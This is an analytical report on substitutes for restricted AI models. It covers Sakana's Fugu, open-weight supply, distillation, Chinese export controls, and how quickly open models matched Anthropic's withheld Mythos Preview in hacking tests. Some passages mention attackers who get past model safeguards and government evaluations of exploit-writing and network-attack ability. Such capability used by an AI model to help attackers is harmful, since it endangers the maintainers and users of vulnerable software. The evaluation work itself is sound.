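Sakana AI also sells Fugu Cyber for security work and describes its results as comparable to those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The company reports 86.9% on CyberGym, a software vulnerability benchmark, and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, which tests the writing of detection rules. In a footnote to a November post, it acknowledged that its launch page for Fugu Cyber didn't include competitors' scores or describe the test conditions. Without that information, the two percentages are not enough to establish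 that the models are comparable.

### What was in the pool

The promise of no export control risk is simpler to question than the benchmark scores, because Fugu relies on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are all closed models from American companies. If a US order stopped those companies from serving foreign customers, as the directive of 12 June did for two Anthropic models, being based in Japan would not protect Sakana from losing all three.

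That directive didn't cover any of the three, so Fugu could operate normally throughout the suspension. But a customer could also have bought Opus 4.8 directly. Fugu offered some extra performance and an easy way to switch between suppliers, but customers were protected from that order because Washington hadn't restricted the older models.

Sakana responds that it can replace any model in the pool. Its launch announcement said that Fugu would route around the disruption if a single provider restricted access, and that Sakana planned to add open models and models of its own. This is a reasonable answer when one company withdraws, but a weaker one when a government can restrict several companies at once. The Decoder made the same objection at launch, noting that this kind of resilience falls short of sovereignty.

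Besides the three named models, Fugu's pool contained open models that Sakana did not identify, according to *Fugu blends models task by task*. The technical report gives no score for Fugu without its closed American models, so it is unclear how much the open models could do on their own.

Fugu's early history suggests that its performance depends heavily on the closed models it uses. The April test version, announced in Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, used an older pool that included GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Fugu Ultra then scored 54.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, and its best worker scored 53.4. By June, Fugu Ultra had gained 19.5 points to reach 73.7, and the best available worker had gained 15.8 to reach 69.2. Sakana had also improved its own training, and the test conditions may have changed, but better closed models probably produced most of the improvement.

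Sakana has kept its promise to add more open models. It started adding NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron family as specialists in areas such as coding and tool use, and described them as a complement to frontier models, not a replacement. NVIDIA is American too, but nobody can withdraw the copies of Nemotron that Sakana already holds. The newer Fugu Max uses Sakana's largest pool of models, many of them open-weight. Sakana compares it mainly with similarly priced models, so its good results there are not a claim to match the strongest restricted models.

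It is less clear whether Fugu Ultra can now work without closed American models. Sakana AI says on the product page that version 2.0 "does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models" and describes the pool as open and specialised. This could mean that the pool contains no closed frontier models, or only that no single one is essential. The company names three models that are not in the pool (Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) but does not fully list those that are. It also keeps secret which models handle each request.

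Customers can't test how Fugu Ultra performs without closed American models, because Sakana fixes its pool of models and says the product needs all of them to perform as advertised. Plain Fugu does let customers exclude models, so a company worried about American restrictions could switch off every closed American model there and measure the result on its own work. It couldn't infer Fugu Ultra's performance from that result.

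Replacing the pool with Sakana's own models will take longer. The company has adapted open-weight models for Japanese users but planned to start training its first language model from scratch in December 2026. It hopes to release the weights of that model, provisionally named Sawara Small, in spring 2027. The name suggests a modest size, and Sakana has published no results showing whether the model could replace a frontier model in the pool.

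Sakana does not offer Fugu to users in the European Union or the rest of the European Economic Area while it works on compliance with privacy and other rules. A German company that lost Fable 5 in June therefore could not switch to Fugu, however well it performed, and Fugu's launch did not shorten the delay for that company.

### A checklist for claims of equivalence

1. Write down the exact versions and the date. A system that equals Fable 5 may still trail the model that replaced it.
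2. Test the task that the restriction concerns, using questions the developers have not seen.
3. Find out who produced each score, and check that both systems had the same harness, tools and grading.
4. Compare the system with the best single model still available, at the same total cost and with a similar time limit.
5. Repeat the test and see whether the lead is larger than the variation between runs.
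6. Look for results from people who do not sell either product.
7. List every model in the worker pool and who controls it. Then remove all those that the same authority could restrict, and test again.
8. Confirm that the people who lost access can actually buy the substitute and run it fast enough for their work.

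## Finding what the substitute still depends on

Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep running it even if Moonshot closes or the Chinese government bans further releases, but they can't be sure of ever getting a better model. Judging how long a substitute will stay good enough requires knowing who could cut off the current version and who the next one depends on.

### Tracing a substitute to its suppliers

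To find what a substitute still depends on, an analyst works backwards from the user's task, asking at each step who supplies what it needs and whether they could stop. Suppose a Danish insurer summarises claims with Kimi K3 through a large hosting company. To continue, the insurer needs the host to keep it as a customer, and the host needs working computers and an agreement with Moonshot, the model's developer. Moonshot has already published the weights, so if this host stops serving the insurer, another can take over.

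The insurer depends on more people to get a better model next year. Moonshot must have the chips and data to train one and must decide to publish its weights, and the Chinese government must let it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the summaries will stay as good as they are but stop improving. An open-weight model that is three months behind the best closed one when releases stop will be 15 months behind a year later.

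An ageing model is a serious problem for a company whose competitors use newer ones. But if a government wants to keep a particular capability from a group, blocking the next version is too late once the group has downloaded a model that can do the task.

### What distillation contributes

Open-weight models may depend on the models they replace, because their developers can train them on those models' outputs, a technique called distillation.

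After a model's initial training, developers improve it with problems and good solutions. They can pay experts to write the solutions, let the model try repeatedly and keep the attempts that pass a check, or get solutions from a stronger model, called the teacher. For a model that solves a problem in a share *p* of its attempts, the average is

attempts per correct solution = 1 ÷ *p*.

A student model that succeeds 10% of the time needs an average of 10 attempts per correct solution, while a teacher that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25. Collecting 100,000 correct solutions would take the student about a million attempts and the teacher about 125,000. The teacher may also solve problems that the student never would.

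This advantage shrinks as the student improves. Once the student succeeds 60% of the time, it needs an average of 1.67 attempts per success, only a third more than the teacher. Distillation therefore helps a developer most when it is far behind on a task, and helps little in overtaking the teacher.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation is not illegal. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

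### The US advisory and the Chinese response

In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they say it is the core of these companies' strategy and makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

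China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

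In its September statement, as Xinhua reports it, the ministry defends the practice in general but does not address the models in the advisory. The comparison with American companies is also incomplete, because many Chinese developers publish their models under licences that allow such use.

The advisory also has weaknesses. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later updates. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 was available for only about 18 of the 37 days between its launch and Moonshot's announcement of K3. Its data could have helped in the last stages of K3's training, but it can't explain most of K3's ability.

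### How much of the catch-up it explains

Public estimates of how much Chinese models depend on distillation are opinions rather than measurements. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cites a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review is good evidence that Chinese organisations study and use distillation, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would be without it. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, since a large effect would strengthen the case for tighter US controls.

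The quantity of training data that came from American models is a poor guide to how much a substitute depends on them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens from American models would equal less than 0.1% of that. But a worked solution to a hard problem can teach a model far more than an ordinary web page of the same length.

A comparison of computing power gives a rough upper limit. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. The measured lag in general capability was about six months on the stricter reading of Epoch AI's data. If Liang's estimate is right, something made up for about 18 months of the lag he described. Distillation could account for part of that, along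 with published research, more efficient training and benchmark scores that overstate what open-weight models can do. However, Liang was speaking to people who might pay for more chips, so his two-year estimate may be too high.

### Whether tighter access would slow open-weight models

If distillation matters a lot, restricting a frontier model causes delay both by turning users away and by denying other developers the model's outputs. Suppose developers of open-weight models usually match a publicly sold model in six months but would need eight if they couldn't train on its outputs. A government that withheld a model and expected a six-month delay would underestimate the delay by two months.

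The differences between tasks are slight evidence of this. Closed developers block many outputs about hacking, which leaves less to copy, and Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, compared with a general average of four. However, Epoch's stricter rule also gives six months for general capability, so the difference may come from the method.

The other possibility is that the developers no longer need American models, because they can use strong open-weight models as teachers instead. Suppose a developer loses a teacher that succeeds 80% of the time and replaces it with an open-weight model that succeeds 70% of the time. The number of attempts per correct solution rises from 1.25 to 1.43, an increase of only 14%. The loss would be greater on problems that only the closed model can solve, and for the developer with the best open-weight model, because it has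 no better open model to learn from.

Tighter access would therefore probably slow the leading open-weight developers somewhat and the others less. Anthropic's withholding of Claude Mythos Preview might have tested this, but the company began selling the similar Fable 5 two months later, so other developers soon had comparable outputs to learn from.

Preventing distillation can also harm ordinary customers. The three US agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. If a company wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer pays for worse answers without knowing it.

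### Developers that keep their models closed

A developer can stop publishing weights for business reasons, without a government order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell their strongest models only as a service. Among Chinese companies, Cheung and Wang report that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and that Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed while publishing most of the other Qwen models. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about revenue from the company's own service.

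Alibaba also offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through an API, but it later published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the decision to keep the earlier model API-only was most likely commercial, because Alibaba has a large cloud business and wants customers to use it. A start-up with few chips has less to lose by letting others run its models.

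Z.ai moved in the opposite direction, from closed to open. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded Z.ai's leaders that they could publish a model and still earn money from it. Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy there, also said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to publish its models to enter the US market. That reason will last as long as the distrust does, while the wish for publicity may fade once a company is well known.

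A company that plans to publish a model's weights can still delay their release. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During these short delays, both companies had the same control over their models as any closed developer.

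### Licence terms on published weights

Leading Chinese developers have also begun to attach conditions to their best models, while Google and Meta have moved the other way and adopted Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*).

| Model | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Larger hosting and fine-tuning services need a commercial agreement |
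| MiniMax M3 | Companies above a revenue threshold need an agreement; some uses are forbidden |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | Custom licence; Alibaba seeks a share of hosts' revenue |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | The largest hosting companies must pass a security review |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. For GLM-5.3, it added a restriction on large companies that let customers run or fine-tune models. If such a company and its affiliates have had more than $10 billion of revenue in any 12 consecutive months, it must pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use of the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers, within reason.

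The clause affects very few companies directly. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that the clause exempts services that only pass requests to another host and products that use the model only for particular features. For an ordinary European company, the licence works much like the MIT licence. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such clause, and by 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the flagship.

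The indirect effect could be much larger. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all far above the threshold, and many hospitals and banks buy AI only through a cloud supplier they have already approved. If Z.ai refused that supplier, these customers would have to approve a smaller host or run the model themselves. Brand and Lambert also point out that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", which could deter companies unsure whether the clause applies to them.

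These licences mainly constrain large, visible companies, which have money to lose in court. They would hardly stop a criminal group with its own server. They also can't change the terms of earlier releases, so anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 can still use it under the old ones.

### What the Chinese government may stop

The Chinese government could prevent Chinese companies from publishing weights, and in 2026 it considered doing so. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), by the US think tank CNAS. Later that month, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source. He also called for laws, monitoring and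 early warning systems to keep AI secure.

Beijing has good reasons to keep allowing open-weight releases. Cheung and Wang write that published weights bring Chinese technology to users abroad and let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the best domestic models. Published weights also allow Chinese government offices and banks to run models offline, where no supplier can cut them off. Webster adds that Chinese officials may expect American developers to encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release.

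Webster thinks a serious threat to Chinese computer systems, or proof that a model helps create a dangerous pathogen, could change this calculation. Even then, officials might require better safeguards instead of banning publication.

One proposal would sort models into three tiers. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, presented it in May at a discussion organised by the Supreme People's Court:

- developers would register basic and general-purpose technology with regulators and could then publish it;
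- strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls;
- developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

This is an academic's proposal, not law, although a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained similar ideas to the public in late July. The effect on foreign users would depend mostly on where the line between the first two tiers falls. If the next Kimi flagship needed a two-month security assessment, the best open-weight model's lag could grow from three months to five, even without a ban.

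On 16 October, China's government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibitions would cover core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. Developers would be unlikely to publish most of these anyway. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft also targets top-ranked foundation models. It could therefore affect the flagship models that foreign users want.

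AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would exempt technology that is already public and access through APIs, websites or apps. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. A foreign company could therefore still send requests to a Chinese developer's servers, but the developer might need a licence to release its next set of weights abroad. That would preserve cheap access to Chinese models while limiting access to new weights, the only form of access that nobody can later withdraw.

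CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interprets China's draft export controls as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. The Commerce Ministry calls the draft routine and says it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The draft's exemptions suggest that Beijing wants to be able to stop particular releases rather than end them all. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared, so the proposal had not stopped frontier releases.

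Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October. The public consultation on the rest was due to close on 15 November, and the government does not appear to have issued final rules by early December.

### Supply from outside China

If Chinese releases stopped, the best open-weight models would probably come from the United States. Judging by the gaps on 3 December, they would be about six months behind closed models, as Amazon's Ergo was, instead of three, as K3.1 Pro was.

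Users would lose nothing on the first day, because they could keep K3.1 Pro, but they would then have to wait for an American model to overtake it. K3.1 Pro is about level with Claude Fable 5.1, which dates from 1 September 2026. If American open-weight models remain 177 days behind, as Ergo was, one will catch up with K3.1 Pro around 25 February 2027. The best open-weight model would therefore stop improving for about 84 days and afterwards trail the frontier by the longer American lag.

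This estimate relies on a single new model, and American developers might fall further behind without Chinese models to learn from. But a halt in China would bring American developers new customers, and several also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and Amazon rents out the servers. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than on one frontier model. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the US government should make safer open-weight models a national priority.

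By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese models were ahead of every European one in October 2026. The best-known European developer of open-weight models is the French company Mistral, which published the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

Models from other countries add more variety than strength. South Korea's Motif published Motif-3 under the MIT licence, and Brand and Lambert consider it impressive for its size. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#17)* that LLM360, a project of a university in Abu Dhabi, released K2-V2 as a fully open model. At 70 billion parameters, K2-V2 is far from the frontier, but others can study and repeat its training, so its users depend less on the original developer for improvements.

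*Latest open artifacts (#23)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) found that more companies were training strong models, even though training costs had risen so quickly that many observers expected only a few developers to survive. The growing number of suppliers lowers the risk that one company's decision will end the supply.

Political risk is harder to diversify because the strongest open-weight models come from two countries. American politicians have proposed limits on open weights too, and a major incident could lead both governments to act at the same time. Suppose China and the United States each have a 20% chance of stopping frontier releases next year. If the decisions were independent, the chance of losing both supplies would be 4%. If the United States were 50% likely to stop once China had, the chance would be 10%.

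Developers have built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, including one for Singapore's national AI programme. If new Qwen releases stopped, they could keep using the current versions, but many would eventually have to switch to another developer's model and repeat their training and testing.

### Three substitutes compared

The table applies the tracing method to three common substitutes. The last column describes products like the original version of Sakana's Fugu, which relied on closed American models.

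| | Downloaded open-weight model | Hosted open-weight model | Orchestration layer over closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cut it off today? | Nobody remotely, if the user owns the hardware | The host, its government, or a developer whose licence covers the host | The orchestration company, the models' developers and their governments |
| What would the user have left? | The same model | The same weights, through another host or on the user's own server | Whatever the remaining models can do |
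| Who decides whether there is a next version? | The model's developer and its government | The same, and a host must also offer it | The closed models' developers and the orchestration company |
| What could slow its improvement? | Fewer chips, less access to closed models' outputs, or a halt in releases | The same, plus stricter licences for hosts | Restrictions on new closed models |
| What is the best precaution? | Keep spare hardware and test models from other countries | Store a copy of the weights and arrange a second host | Test it with all the closed models switched off |

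## A worked judgement: restricting AI that finds software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About seven months later, anyone could download a model that did roughly as well in simulated network attacks. Some large organisations used the time to fix flaws much faster than before, but many volunteers who maintain open-source software could not keep up with the flaw reports.

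### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic announced the decision on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received the model to secure their own software. So did more than 40 others that build or maintain critical systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

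The restriction was meant to keep attackers from using AI to find software flaws and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. It was to last until Anthropic had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models. Anthropic made the rule and enforced it by deciding who got access. It used a place on the partner list as a proxy for not being an attacker, so it also shut out nearly all the world's defenders.

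Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, so it wanted to give the people who look after important software a head start, not to keep the capability from attackers for good. The restriction therefore succeeded to the extent that it delayed attackers and that defenders used the delay.

The length of the delay depends on the skill. Finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and carrying an attack through a whole network are different skills, and substitutes for Mythos Preview did not become available for all three at the same time.

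One substitute was a closed model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month. CAISI later tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with their outer safeguards switched off. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on known flaws in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Anyone whose requests passed OpenAI's safeguards could use GPT-5.5, so Anthropic was withholding from them only what Mythos Preview could do better. An attacker who wanted no safeguards and no monitoring had to wait for an open-weight model.

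### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The best-known argument that Anthropic had withheld very little came from AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. In April its founder, Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and reported the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Each model answered once, without tools. Most were open-weight, but at least one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was closed.

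All eight models recognised the first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The second flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was subtler and had been in the code for 27 years. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, explained it fully and Kimi K2 explained part of it, but Qwen3 32B wrongly judged the code safe.

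After a reader raised the question, Fort also tested whether the models could recognise repaired code. Six models each examined the corrected FreeBSD code three times, and 12 of the 18 answers still reported a flaw. A model that called all code flawed would also have scored eight out of eight on the first test, so that score is weak evidence that the models could search for flaws unaided.

False alarms matter much more in a real search, because nearly all the code is sound. Suppose a project has 10,000 sections of code and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but also flags two-thirds of the sound sections will produce 6,670 reports, of which 6,660 are false. The rate should be lower on ordinary code, which resembles flawed code less closely than repaired code does. But even if the model flagged only 1% of the sound sections, about 100 of its 110 reports would be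 false.

Mythos Preview did far better than that on real projects. By 22 May, security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of its more serious reports about open-source software and found 90.6% of them valid, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026).

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE told the models where to look and gave them hints. Fort acknowledges this and describes the results as an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He also argues that a well-designed harness can narrow the search in much the same way. In a comment on the essay, he says that AISLE's complete system matches and sometimes surpasses Mythos at finding new flaws in heavily tested software.

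That may be true, but it isn't evidence about open-weight models alone. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE's system combines closed models with open ones that the company has trained on its own security expertise. AISLE also has a commercial interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model.

Open-weight models can find some previously unknown software flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, which argues against relying on restrictions on AI models, reports that a researcher used Kimi K3 to find such flaws soon after the model was released. This one case doesn't show how much searching was needed or how many false alarms the model raised.

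It is also unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Those advantages save a great deal of human checking, but withholding them matters much less than withholding the ability to find flaws would.

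### How far open-weight models trailed in hacking tests

The most useful measurements of an attacker's other two skills come from governments. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first part consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking encryption. AISI grouped them by the experience a person would need:

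- 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience;
- 25 for those with about one to three years in security;
- 19 for those with three to ten years;
- 8 for experts with more than ten.

Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

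The second part was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Each model made ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

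AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from a smaller set of tests. A model may also stall because it can't keep a long plan going, rather than because it lacks the security skill for the next step. The simulation had no defenders responding to the attack, so a real, well-guarded company would be a harder target.

AISI's overall estimate was a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the average costs were:

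| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Comparable closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and DeepSeek raised its prices in August. Its output prices rose by 4.6-fold at most. Even if the whole cost of V4-Pro had risen that much, a task would have cost about $1.29.

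AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The closed models that GLM-5.2 had equalled all predated those jumps. The network simulation shows how large the jump was. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. In *The 'Mythos Moment'*, profserious reports that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts in April.

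CAISI reached a similar estimate in the same month, judging GLM-5.2's hacking skills to be about level with those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. But GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused the ExploitBench tasks it tried, so the model's safeguards would have done little to stop an attacker.

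The available estimates fall in a fairly narrow range:

| Source | Open-weight model | Kind of work | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Mixed | 6–10 months |
| Study of task length, 2026 | GLM-5 | Tasks timed by human professionals | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Almost 7 months |
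| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Exploits and puzzles | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Mostly exploits | 6–7 months |

The 5.7-month figure comes from a study summarised in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*. For the study, ten security professionals helped estimate how long 291 tasks would take a person. The two highest figures for 2026 come from the work most like a real attack. An average based on short puzzles may therefore underestimate how long it would be before an attacker could replace a restricted model.

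### Two forecasts from April 2026

Suppose a government had wanted to know when attackers would have an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview. A simple forecast adds the usual lag to the restricted model's release date:

arrival = release date + usual lag.

With AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months, the equivalent should have appeared between 7 August and 7 November 2026.

That assumes the restricted model is an ordinary step forward, but Mythos Preview was not. Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests into one scale and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests measure how well a model writes exploits. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

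An unusually large step should take longer to match. Suppose closed models normally gain one point a month on some scale, and open-weight models follow six months behind. A closed model that comes out on 1 April, seven points above the trend, has reached a level that ordinary progress would reach on 1 November. Open-weight models would get there six months after that, on 1 May of the next year. The adjusted forecast is therefore

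arrival = release date + usual lag + months ahead of trend.

| Usual lag | Simple forecast | Forecast adjusted by seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 months (AISI, July 2026) | August to November 2026 | March to June 2027 |
| 6–7 months (Epoch AI, October 2026) | October to November 2026 | May to June 2027 |
| 6–10 months (AISI, 2025 models) | October 2026 to February 2027 | May to September 2027 |

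A forecaster in April would have had to use something like the last row, because the other two estimates did not exist yet. The uncertainty in Epoch's figure matters even more. With a lag of 4 to 7 months and an adjustment of 3 to 13 months, the adjusted forecast runs from November 2026 to December 2027. A 13-month range is little help in deciding how quickly to replace a hospital's old software, though it suggests that a match before November would have been surprising.

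### Checking the forecasts

Open-weight models matched Mythos Preview in simulated network attacks about when the simple forecast predicted. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on these networks. Neither model completed the hardest one.

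Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview on security tests. K3.1 Pro had therefore probably reached Mythos Preview's level in this kind of work when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 6.9 months after Project Glasswing began. An earlier open-weight model might have matched the slightly weaker Mythos Preview, in which case the delay was shorter.

Adjusting for the jump made the forecast worse by at least four months. The adjustment assumes that open-weight models keep improving at their old pace after the closed frontier leaps ahead. But AISI found that the lag broadly held while both groups became more capable, so open-weight models made a similar leap within the usual time. Moonshot may have used the kinds of training that produced the leap in closed models, or trained its model on the outputs of Fable 5, which went on sale in June. The evidence covers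 one model on three networks, but it comes from a public body with no product to sell.

The adjusted forecast could still prove right about exploits. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That score was higher than those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is weak evidence of parity because Epoch AI had already judged in June that the best models were close to CyberGym's practical maximum. On the harder ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed both closed models. On ExploitGym, another hard test, it solved 105 of 869 tasks (12%) within two hours each, according to Z.ai figures reported by noze.

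ExploitBench scores also include successes that used a flaw other than the one the test intended. According to noze, the share of successes that used the intended flaw ranged from 36.4% to 83.1%, depending on the model. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the scores would mislead a reader who wants to know whether a model can exploit a particular flaw.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models. If that lag is counted from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, the model matches closed models from January or February 2026, well before Mythos Preview, which would leave it clearly behind. If the lag is counted from the October estimate, GLM-5.3 matches closed models from mid-March to mid-April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That would put the two models close, but it would not confirm that they are equal.

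The delay for an attacker who relied on open-weight models therefore differed by skill:

| Skill | Evidence on substitutes | Delay after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out | Several older models could do it | None |
| Searching a large project with few false alarms | Some successes, but no good measure of open-weight models alone | Unclear, possibly short |
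| Carrying an attack through a simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | About 7 months |
| Writing exploits for known flaws | GLM-5.3 still behind or roughly level in the autumn | Probably at least 6 months |

These figures assume that an attacker would otherwise have used Mythos Preview from the first day. They also leave out attackers who got past the safeguards on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, for whom the delay was shorter.

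In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that restricting Mythos no longer mattered much. The security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just called for urgent preparation, and Uren took them to believe that governments could no longer confine such capabilities to well-meaning users. This was right as a forecast, but the best open-weight model in June scored only 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos. The restriction was therefore still keeping considerable capability out of general use, and defenders had more than four months left before K3.1 Pro arrived.

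### What defenders did with the time

Defenders did not all get the same head start. Measured to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, it depended on when Anthropic admitted them:

| Defenders | Earliest access | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 or so organisations | 7 April | 6.9 months |
| About 150 more organisations | 2 June | 5.1 months |
| Security professionals who qualified for a wider programme | 6 October | 1 month |
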